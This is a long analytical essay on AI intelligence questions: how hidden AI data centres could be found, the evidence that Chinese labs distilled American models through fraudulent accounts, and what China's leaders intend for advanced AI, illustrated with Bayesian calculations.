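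Some analysts see repairs as the main obstacle to hiding a large AI data centre. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by cleaning or reconnecting a cable by hand. A state could instead install many spare chips and connections, at great cost, but training would still take longer.

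Once running, such a site would be hard to detect. In a current faster than about 0.17 metres per second, its heat would warm the sea surface by less than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, which a sensor might pick up from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound.

Building the site would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables a large site would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions. Few shipyards can make the pressure-resistant hulls, and those shipyards are visible from space. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a data centre on land. This is convincing because a data centre needs constant repairs.

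Splitting the chips among many small sites is probably the most serious obstacle to finding them. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, linked for one large training run. Each would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes and below the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centres, and Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that the industry is increasingly interested in training across campuses. Scher and Thiergart think a state might well accept a 30 percent higher cost for this, though the figure is only illustrative.

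Better chips will make small sites more capable. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for three years, the work of a 130 MW site would need about 32 MW.

But a state that split 100,000 chips among 20 sites would take on other risks. It would need 20 buildings and 20 sets of staff, and would still have to obtain all the chips. The sites would also have to exchange data throughout the training run, so they could not be cut off from outside networks as a single site could, and an intelligence agency might notice the connections between them.

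For these reasons Scher and Thiergart advise governments to track chips from the factory instead of relying on finding hidden buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the relevant chips. The plan is sensible for new chips, but it would miss those already sold, including the hundreds of thousands that smugglers may have taken into China.

### What agents, intercepts and sensors add

A human source can identify a site that looks ordinary from outside, and hundreds of people usually help build a leading AI model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These totals probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres, any of whom might reveal a site.

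Hiding a site usually means involving more people. For instance, a state that wanted to put its data centre underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of the work, whose employees could reveal the site. But Baker and colleagues are unsure how reliable human sources would be, because a government could restrict the project to a small, carefully vetted group and watch its members closely. The group could be even smaller if AI systems took over more of the engineering.

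Spies can work without the cooperation of the country under suspicion, while whistleblower programmes and official interviews work best with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on these agencies too.

Intercepting the data centre's own traffic would be of limited use. During a training run on one site, the chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but only over the internal network. Koopmanschap and Barten expect little external traffic, and operators could eliminate it by disconnecting the network from the outside. An agency would probably learn more from the messages of officials, chip suppliers and builders, who have to arrange deliveries and payments.

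Physical sensors can pick up vibration from cooling machinery, noise and electromagnetic signals. They are especially useful for underground sites, which cameras can't see into, although dampening the vibration could defeat them. Koopmanschap and Barten call this kind of collection "a confirmation tool, not a search tool". The sensors have to be close to the site, so an agency must already suspect a place before it can use them.

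The same is true at sea. At the sensor range Teague and colleagues estimate, listening devices would have to be inside the other country's territorial waters, and a standard buoy lasts only about eight hours. A small robot submarine with sonar could map several hectares of seabed and find any capsules on it. But an agency would first need to know which stretch of coast to search, and a country guarding its coast might detect the submarine. If the agency had followed a cable-laying ship, it could send the submarine to where the ship had stopped.

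It is unclear how much of this work intelligence agencies already do for AI. When ChinaTalk published an estimate of China's computing power, it expressed hope that the American government secretly had a credible figure of its own, so it evidently did not know whether one existed. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can completely rule out an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

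### One hidden site among 800

A single suspicious sign is weak evidence that a site is a hidden AI data centre. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 sites in the world draw more than 10 MW and one of them is a hidden AI data centre. A test, perhaps a program that examines satellite images, has a 90 percent chance of flagging the hidden site and a 5 percent chance of flagging each ordinary one. It would flag about 40 ordinary sites on average, so a flagged site would have only about a 2 percent chance of being the hidden one.

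The error rates are invented, but the number of sites is realistic. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite this range as probably too low. According to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), China alone had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centres in 2023, although that category may not match the 10 MW threshold.

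The test wrongly flags about 40 of the 799 ordinary sites, or 5 percent. The chance that a flagged site is the right one is therefore only about 2 percent, since 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 40) = 0.022. Now suppose that analysts apply further tests with the same error rates, whose mistakes are unrelated, and suspect only the sites that every test flags.

| Number of tests | Ordinary sites flagged by all | Chance that all flag the hidden site | Chance that a flagged site is the hidden one |
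|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 90% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 81% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 73% | 88% |

If the tests run one after another, the cheapest should usually come first. Satellite images could cover all 800 sites and leave about 41. Power records or purchase notices might then reduce these to about three, few enough for an agency to try to recruit an employee at each site or place a sensor nearby. Without the public search, the agency would have to investigate all 800 sites and would use most of its agents and sensors on ordinary data centres.

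Requiring every test to agree also makes an agency more likely to miss a hidden site. With three tests, it would miss the site about 27 percent of the time, and a state hiding the site would try to make each test fail. An agency with a strong reason to suspect a site should therefore not drop it just because one cheap test found nothing.

The calculation also depends heavily on the tests making unrelated mistakes. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. But a cryptocurrency mine has both large cooling equipment and a constant load, so both tests could wrongly flag it. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the 40 false alarms from the first, a site flagged by both would have only about a 4 percent chance of being the right one, instead of 29 percent. A report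 from an employee would be a better second test, since it would not depend on how the building looked or how much power it used.

Disguising the data centre as a factory would make the search harder still, because analysts would have to consider every large industrial site as well as the known data centres. With 8,000 candidates instead of 800, a site flagged by three tests would be the right one about 42 percent of the time.

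Sometimes the secret source should come first. Suppose an informant names a building, and analysts think there is an even chance that the report is true. A single satellite test with the same error rates would raise that probability to about 95 percent if it flagged the building, or lower it to about 10 percent if it did not. Starting with an informant would suit the 20 small sites that Scher and Thiergart describe, although the satellite test would have to rely on something other than cooling towers. A satellite search would probably miss all 20, but an informant who knew one address could lead an agency to the rest through shared suppliers, staff and network links.

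## How much Chinese models owe to American ones

An open-weight model is easier to examine than a hidden data centre because anyone can download it. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so researchers can measure how far these trail the best American systems. It is harder to find out how the companies built such capable models. American companies and the US government allege that several Chinese companies trained their models on answers taken from American models without permission.

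The allegation matters to the debate over chip exports. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), people wrongly treat the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as proof that export controls have failed. If much of that progress came from copying American models, the controls may be working better than the test scores suggest.

### How far Chinese models trail

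Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests. Analysts calculate the Chinese lag by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* puts the American lead on this index at about seven months. The institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, found that the best Chinese models stayed a few months behind from early 2025 until April 2026.

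A lag in months depends on how fast the leaders are improving as well as on the gap in ability. If American models gain 12 points a year on an index, a Chinese model that trails by 7 points is seven months behind. If they gain 24 points a year, the same 7 points amount to three and a half months. If American progress sped up and the lag stayed at seven months, the gap in ability would therefore be growing.

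An average over many tests also hides differences between skills. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which cites two assessments of cyber ability. In September an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That ranking covers only open-weight models, so it does not show how far the model lags behind the leading American ones.

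The committees concluded that it was no longer safe to assume that China was six months behind in cybersecurity. Their comparison implies a lag of about five months, which is hardly different. A better reason for concern is that anyone can download Zhipu's model and, according to the committees, remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, whereas Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its dangers.

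These comparisons measure the time between releases, and laboratories in both countries may have stronger models that outsiders cannot test. They also do not show where an ability came from. A Chinese model that writes like Anthropic's Claude, or even introduces itself as Claude, may have been trained on answers its developer got from Claude, or on the many AI-written pages on the public web.

### What the American companies disclosed

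Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model can also write practice tasks, or grade the weaker model's attempts at them. American companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

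OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. On 12 February 2026 it told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was still taking results from American models and had found new ways to hide this, according to a memo described by Taipei Times (2026). Google reported similar activity but did not name those responsible (CNAS, 2026). *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that one of Google's cases involved 100,000 queries.

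Anthropic made the most detailed accusation, saying on 23 February 2026 that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had got access through resellers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request data that led to particular researchers |
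| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request and network data, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic was well placed to know what reached its own servers, and it said that other companies had seen some of the same actors. But it published no logs or account records, and no independent auditor has reported on them. It also had an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the Chinese companies and supports export controls.

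Anthropic says the requests did not look like Chinese engineers using Claude for everyday work, because variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. This is good evidence of systematic collection. MiniMax also moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, but this is weaker evidence because many ordinary customers switch quickly too.

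Anthropic's figures also show that the number of exchanges explains little about how much each company gained from Claude. MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1 percent. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 or so exchanges could help with a particular skill. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes using about 800,000 examples written by R1 to teach smaller models to reason. But the main training run of a large model uses trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Assuming each exchange with Claude produced 2,000 tokens, the three companies collected about 33 billion. They would have used these mainly to refine models they had already trained on much more text.

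Chinese publications provide evidence independent of American companies. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026, some of which aimed to acquire the reasoning abilities of Western models. It also found that Chinese military and police bodies were using models built partly in this way. These papers are strong evidence that Chinese researchers distil Western models, but a university's paper does not show how a company trained its main product.

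The companies also had a practical motive. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes a Chinese team that tried buying training data from domestic suppliers and found the quality so poor that it was a waste of time. Answers from a leading American model would be an attractive substitute.

### The advisory of September 2026

The US government took up the charge in 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a White House memo of 23 April, and a State Department cable that week named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to GMA Network. On 22 July the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, said only that Moonshot "may have" run a covert platform for large-scale distillation, according to a release from the House Committee on Homeland Security.

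The caution was gone seven weeks later, on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, issued a joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

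The agencies went further than the companies by stating which American models had helped train which Chinese ones. They wrote, for example, that Moonshot had used OpenAI's GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could tell from its logs that someone in Moonshot's network had asked Fable 5 many questions, but not what Moonshot did with the answers. To conclude that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on them, the agencies must have relied on something else, perhaps informants, intercepts, Chinese technical papers or an inference from the dates.

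Readers can check some of the dates themselves. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and customers were using Kimi K3 by early September, so Fable 5's answers probably influenced only the last part of K3's training. The dates are a bigger problem for the account of DeepSeek. According to SecureWorld, the agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to its V3 and R1 models and listed GPT-5, Grok 4 and several versions of Claude among the sources. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those American models came out, so their answers could have gone only into later updates that DeepSeek issued under the same names. Of the models listed, only some versions of GPT-4 were available early enough to have been used for the original V3 and R1.

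One of the advisory's best-known points is that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 was misleading because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. That may be true, but the point is weaker because the figure applied to the original V3, and most of the distillation the agencies described came later. The agencies did not calculate a cost of their own.

Part of the advisory repeats what companies had already published. It cites industry disclosures about networks of false accounts and includes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had reported in February. Anthropic had also been sharing technical evidence with the authorities, so the agencies did not confirm all of its findings independently. The accusations against Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai were not in Anthropic's post, but the agencies may have received them from other American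 companies. The NSA's involvement doesn't prove that the agencies used intercepts, since the NSA also publishes ordinary security advice.

The agencies were most guarded about Beijing's role. They wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation*. SecureWorld points out that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop reports that they think Chinese leaders tacitly encouraged the practice without ordering it. Awareness is a modest claim, because the government could easily have known about something American companies had complained about in public for months.

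### The House report of November 2026

The two House committees published their report on 20 November, after seven months of investigation (House Select Committee on the CCP, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). They collected documents and held briefings with Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and added a classified annex.

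The records of these three companies support the committees' finding that American firms rely on Chinese models. Airbnb had used Alibaba's models in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere had built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60 percent of the tokens in its American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure doesn't include use by companies that run the models on their own machines.

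None of this shows how the Chinese companies trained the models. An American customer receives a finished model and would normally know no more about its training than the developer publishes. The committees nevertheless found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. In the foreword, the chairmen attribute the evidence of extraction to "federal investigations", and they cite the September advisory among their sources. Anthropic's account, the advisory and the House report therefore probably rest on some of the same evidence, so they are not three independent sources.

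The committees also concluded that American companies sell training data to Chinese developers, who don't need false accounts to get it. They also found that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations would not detect. Uren calls this finding "a bit handwavy", since the same is true of any AI system.

The word "much" is the hardest part of the committees' claim to support. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, had told the select committee in April 2026 that distillation campaigns were serious but did not fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories. He argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognise real innovations in the laboratories' published work.

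The America First Policy Institute, by contrast, argues that the steady lag of Chinese models behind American ones points to copying. It reasons that copying each new American model would keep Chinese developers a consistent few months behind, whereas independent discoveries would come less regularly. The lag fits copying, but it would also fit Chinese researchers reading American papers, learning from each release what is possible, and taking some months to reproduce it by their own methods.

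American officials have drawn opposite conclusions from the same allegation. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that on the day of the advisory the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China could "never get ahead" because it distils American models. The committees' chairmen warned that Beijing was using stolen intelligence to close the gap. Bessent's argument would hold for a company that only imitated, but it is much weaker for one that uses copied answers to save time and money on work it also does itself.

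### The Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry called the advisory's claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. It said distillation was common practice around the world, including among American companies, and accused the United States of "anxiety and double standards". A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to its own technological strength.

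The ministry's defence of distillation does not answer the specific charge of using false accounts and breaking terms of use. The complaint of double standards has more substance. CyberScoop notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission. Chen and Li (2026) also objected, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* in the state newspaper Global Times, that the agencies had given no evidence. The agencies did give details, but published no records that an outsider could examine.

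The accused companies have said much less. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Anthropic's allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer AP's questions about the advisory.

DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in September 2025, the company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that V3, the model R1 was built on, had learned from AI-written text on the web. DeepSeek has also acknowledged using synthetic data (data generated by models), but it has not fully explained how it obtained the data that turned V3 into R1, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. The denial covers only R1 and OpenAI, and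 outsiders cannot check it.

### What the classified annex could add

The annex may contain intercepts, or it may exist mainly to protect the American companies' confidential records and methods of detection. Its usefulness depends on which part of the accusation it supports, because each part needs different evidence.

| Claim | Public support | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies collected American models' answers in bulk | Several American companies' disclosures and Chinese research papers | An independent audit of the American companies' logs |
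| They used the answers to train particular models | The advisory's statements and some matching dates | Training records or staff accounts from the Chinese companies |
| Beijing knew | The agencies' judgement that it "likely" did | Internal Chinese government messages |
| Beijing directed the work | None | Orders, funding conditions or messages between officials and companies |
| Copying explains much of China's progress | The steady lag, which has other explanations | Training a model with and without the copied answers |

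Secret collection is most likely to help with the second, third and fourth claims. An intercepted message from a ministry telling a company to extract a particular skill from Claude would show that the extraction was state policy and not just a commercial dispute, and Washington might then respond to Beijing as well as to the companies. Without such evidence, the public record supports action against the companies but not a claim that the state ordered the campaign.

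Secret intelligence would add less by naming the people involved, because Anthropic says it had already traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers from its own data. A classified file might confirm that those researchers were acting on their employer's instructions, which would matter in a prosecution or a sanctions decision.

An outside reader can be fairly confident of the first claim without the annex, because several American companies have reported the practice and Chinese researchers have published papers on distilling Western models. The exact totals are less certain, because each company counted its own traffic. An auditor trusted by both the companies and the public could check a sample of the logs without publishing customers' data or revealing how the companies detect false accounts.

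To judge the state's role, outsiders have to rely on people who have read the classified material. The chairmen who issued the report are both Republicans. It would be somewhat reassuring if Democratic members with access to the annex said that it supported the same conclusion, though they would be judging the same agencies' evidence. The existence of an annex is not itself evidence, but the experiments on falsely marked documents suggest that people would trust the report more because part of it is secret, whatever that part contains.

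The annex probably cannot settle how much of China's progress came from copying, because the Chinese developers may not know either. They could find out by training the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without, and comparing the results. Public researchers could run a smaller version of this experiment without secret information, using an open-weight model and a teacher whose owner permits distillation. This would show how much a given number of answers can improve a model.

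American countermeasures could provide another test. The agencies advised companies to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. If companies do this effectively and Chinese developers depend heavily on copying, the lag on Epoch AI's index should grow over the following model generations. The increase might take time to appear because, as CNAS points out, Chinese developers can distil from each other once one of them has acquired an ability. An unchanged lag would be harder to interpret, since the countermeasures might have failed.

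## What Beijing intends to do with advanced AI

The classified annex might show whether Chinese officials ordered companies to copy American models. A wider question is whether China's leaders want advanced AI mainly for factories, hospitals and schools, or are trying to build general AI before the United States does. People often assume that only spies could find out.

Beijing's intentions for advanced AI affect how cautious American companies are willing to be. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that these companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian attributes this partly to a fear that China has a secret advantage that tests of its models do not capture.

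### The official assessment of March 2026

In its annual unclassified report on foreign threats, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". It attributed the rapid spread of Chinese AI to the country's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. The agencies cited no source for these claims.

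In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, publicly issued a plan for China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. DigiChina's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) is a translation of it. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020 and lead the world in some technologies by 2025. It also set targets for the size of the core AI industry, rising from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030.

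The plan's statement of goals does not name the United States. "Displace" is a fair inference, since China could hardly become the world's primary centre without overtaking the leading country, but the word makes a national ambition sound like a campaign against one rival.

ODNI (2025) wrote that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The 2026 edition dropped "almost certainly", and the agencies did not explain the change, which could reflect new intelligence or just an edit for length. The 2025 edition also went beyond the 2017 plan in claiming that the PLA probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people. This claim may come from an intercept, but analysts could also have inferred it from the PLA's public requests concerning deepfakes. The AI section of the 2026 edition omits it.

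The 2026 assessment contains nothing about China's aims for AI that a reader of public documents could not have known. The agencies also assessed that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification. But Beijing does not publish its war plans, so this judgement must rest on secret reports, on inference from such things as military readiness, or on both.

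The agencies can therefore publish a judgement about undeclared plans when they have one and want to share it, but they published none about whether Beijing has an undeclared plan for general AI. They may not have reached a judgement, or they may have kept it for the classified briefings offered to policymakers in the foreword.

### Economic use or general AI

The research organisation RAND starts from the same goal of leadership by 2030 but interprets it differently. According to its *Full Stack* (2025), Chinese leaders want AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. Discussion in Beijing is mostly about practical uses, whereas people in Washington sometimes speak of a "race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

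RAND's evidence is mainly about industrial policy. It includes an $8.2 billion state-led fund for start-ups, a national network to pool computing power, and a target of more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries by 2030. In 2017 the State Council set a target of 10 trillion yuan, or roughly $1.4 trillion, for AI-related industries, so RAND and the intelligence agencies may be interpreting the same plan.

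Other public evidence points to widespread use. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who concentrate on domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer. A Reuters investigation, published in The Business Times as *Inside China’s drive to build an AI-native generation*, drew on school visits, procurement records and provincial education plans. It found that nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities have adopted binding plans for AI in schools, and that Ningxia and Gansu intend to include AI literacy in school entrance exams by 2027.

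These plans are better evidence of Beijing's intentions than a speech, because provinces have to hire teachers and change exams to carry them out. But they do not show that Beijing is uninterested in the most advanced models. Reuters found that China hopes early lessons will produce the home-grown innovators it needs for major breakthroughs.

Chinese companies' behaviour is also hard to interpret. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their pursuit of other kinds of progress to both Beijing's priorities and limits on the industry. One limit is the shortage of chips, which RAND says forces companies to ration computing power. A company without enough chips might concentrate on applications even if it and the government would both prefer to build the world's largest model.

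The American decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip offers a partial test of whether the chip shortage or policy better explains Chinese developers' past behaviour. If they use the new chips mostly for bigger training runs, the shortage probably explains more. The result would be better evidence of the companies' preferences than of those of China's leaders.

Hannas and colleagues at CSET also began with the 2017 plan, but they gave more weight to its research goals, such as brain-inspired intelligence. They used Chinese websites, papers and public announcements to identify about 30 organisations whose work they considered relevant to general AI. In 2017, for example, a national laboratory led by the search company Baidu said it would build a research platform for general AI. In 2021, Alibaba's research arm said it wanted to build the world's leading general model.

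Translation can make such statements sound more dramatic than they are. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general AI". Hannas and colleagues preferred "general AI" because the hundreds of documents they examined used the term for more broadly capable AI, which need not match a human being. An analyst who reads "AGI" in a translated plan may therefore wrongly think Chinese officials intend to race to human-level machines.

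CSET drew a weaker inference from the State Council's stated aim of a "first-mover advantage" in AI. Hannas and colleagues took the phrase to imply an ever-widening lead, because AI might be able to produce better versions of itself. But the plan's statement of goals does not mention self-improving AI, and the phrase could simply mean the ordinary benefits of entering a market early.

The CSET study is good evidence that Chinese institutes and companies want to build general AI, but weaker evidence of what the top leaders have decided, because an institute may use ambitious language to win funding and Alibaba has its own commercial aims. Qian argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat a few examples as typical of the whole country.

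The same evidence about robots can support both readings. RAND includes robotics among the industries that Beijing wants AI to power. Hannas and colleagues note that some researchers think a general AI needs something like a body, so that it can learn from the results of its own actions. A state grant for humanoid robots could be meant to help factories, advance general AI, or do both.

The readings are partly compatible, because China's leaders could want to lead the world in AI by 2030, spend most of their money on industry, and also fund research on general AI. The readings differ on what the leaders would do if they had to choose, for instance between keeping chips in factories and hospitals and using them to train one very large model. The public documents don't settle this, and the leaders may not have decided either.

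### What Xi says in public

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026) reports that he promoted open-source technology and challenged American influence over the rules for AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him saying AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country".

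Xi's attendance is better evidence of greater emphasis on AI than of a new aim. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, interprets it as a sign that Beijing is turning AI from a technology priority into a pillar of its geopolitical strategy, but the State Council had already called AI a strategic technology and a focus of international competition in 2017.

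At home, however, Xi had called for self-reliance in AI hardware and software at an April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, according to RAND. He may have been sincere both times, since a country can want to be self-reliant and still want foreigners to use its products.

Victor writes that China specialists disagree over whether to trust the Party's internal or external messages, and its words or its actions. He thinks outsiders will rarely know with confidence whether a statement reflects one official's view, a consensus among leaders or a reaction to events. In the same month as the Shanghai speech, for example, commerce ministry officials were reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models. Someone who treated the speech as a forecast would have expected the models to stay open. A spy at the ministry could have reported the talks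 but not their outcome, which the officials had not yet decided.

### Do intentions need secret sources?

Matheny, the former IARPA director, told The Cipher Brief that secrets helped with forecasts of leadership decisions in closed countries. Victor argues that open sources are usually the foundation for judging mysteries, such as the intentions of Chinese leaders. Neither published figures to support his view.

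They were mostly describing different problems. Matheny's short-term questions from ACE were often about secrets, because leaders may already have made a decision and told a few subordinates. Long-term intentions, by contrast, are largely mysteries.

The 2022 Party congress is an example of the first problem. Victor reports that the *Wall Street Journal* described the planned leadership appointments more accurately than any other major news organisation. Someone knew the plans before the public did, so an intelligence agency with a source in the right office could have learned them. The newspaper's reporting suggests that even a closely held decision may leak by other routes. Victor also warns that respectable outlets have published thinly sourced stories about Chinese politics, including one about Xi's supposed "feverish paranoia".

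Xi's policy on official information shows how a leader's plans can change. In his first term he introduced a transparency initiative, and officials put more policy documents, court proceedings and statistics online. By the 2020s he had reversed course. A stolen copy of the original instructions would have been a genuine record of what Xi had decided, but an analyst who used it to predict the next decade would have expected more openness.

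China's AI policy has changed in a similar way. RAND concludes that American export controls and other tensions pushed Beijing towards self-reliance and strategic competition. Nobody could have stolen a full account of that policy in 2017, because it was partly a response to decisions the United States had not yet made.

Secret collection on Chinese leaders has a mixed record at best. According to a study of declassified estimates that Victor cites, American analysts in the early years of Communist rule had few advantages over academics and journalists in understanding the Party's inner workings. Neither the agencies nor the journalist Edgar Snow, who had unusual access to Mao's circle, foresaw the economic catastrophe of the Great Leap Forward.

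The agencies may do better now. The CIA's director said in 2024 that it had more than doubled its spending on China during his tenure. But Xi has moved important decisions into a smaller group, so foreign services have fewer people to recruit who know his decisions. A good source in that group would be more valuable than before, but their reports would be harder to check against those of other sources.

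Centralisation helps readers of open sources, because the Party controls the Chinese media so closely that a change in what they publish can indicate a change in policy. Alice Miller, a former CIA media analyst, thinks analysts can infer the leadership's goals by reading this material rigorously, as they did in earlier decades. This works best for policies that the Party has to tell its own officials to follow, and would be much less useful for a decision that only a handful of people needed to know about.

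### A stolen order

Suppose an agency steals an order in which the central Party leadership gives a single state-run project 100,000 advanced chips, a budget and a deadline to build general AI. Before the theft, an analyst thought there was a 10 percent chance that the leaders had approved such a project.

She thinks the agency would have had a 20 percent chance of obtaining an order like this if the leaders had approved the project, and a 1 percent chance if they had not. Without their approval, the document could be a forgery, a draft the leaders rejected, or a ministry's bid for money written as if it had already succeeded. Her estimate that they approved the project therefore rises from 10 percent to (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 69 percent.

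The find should raise her estimate a great deal, but how much depends on how likely a misleading document is. If that chance were 5 percent instead of 1 percent, her estimate would rise only to 31 percent.

The order would require officials to gather about 4 percent of China's estimated computing power and find a site with a large supply of electricity. Suppose analysts then found construction and chip purchases that were five times as likely if the project was real as if it was not. The probability that it was real would rise from 69 percent to about 92 percent. Public sources might provide much of this evidence.

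The size of the project and the rank of whoever ordered it also matter. China has been open about its interest in general AI. It has a Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced its own project in 2021. So a secret order for another institute of ordinary size should hardly change an analyst's view. Neither should an order from a city government, since cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen have set up state-backed AI laboratories.

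Even a genuine order from China's leaders shows only what they intend when they give it. If there were a 15 percent chance each year that they would cancel the project or change its purpose, it would have a 61 percent chance of lasting three years. An analyst who was 92 percent sure that the order was genuine would then be only about 56 percent sure that the project would still exist in its original form after three years.

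The order would not show whether the project could succeed. RAND considers China's industrial policy inefficient at allocating AI chips to companies, so a state project might get less out of 100,000 chips than a private developer would.

### An overheard remark

Suppose the agency intercepts a conversation in which Xi tells a colleague that China must build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before the United States does, whatever it takes. He would be more likely to say this if he had approved the project, but he might also say it to encourage the colleague, to test a reaction, or because he had just read an alarming briefing. If the chance of hearing the remark were 30 percent with approval and 10 percent without it, the analyst's estimate that Xi had approved the project would rise from 10 to 25 percent.

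If Xi instead dismissed superintelligence as an American obsession, the estimate should also change only slightly, perhaps falling to about 4 percent.

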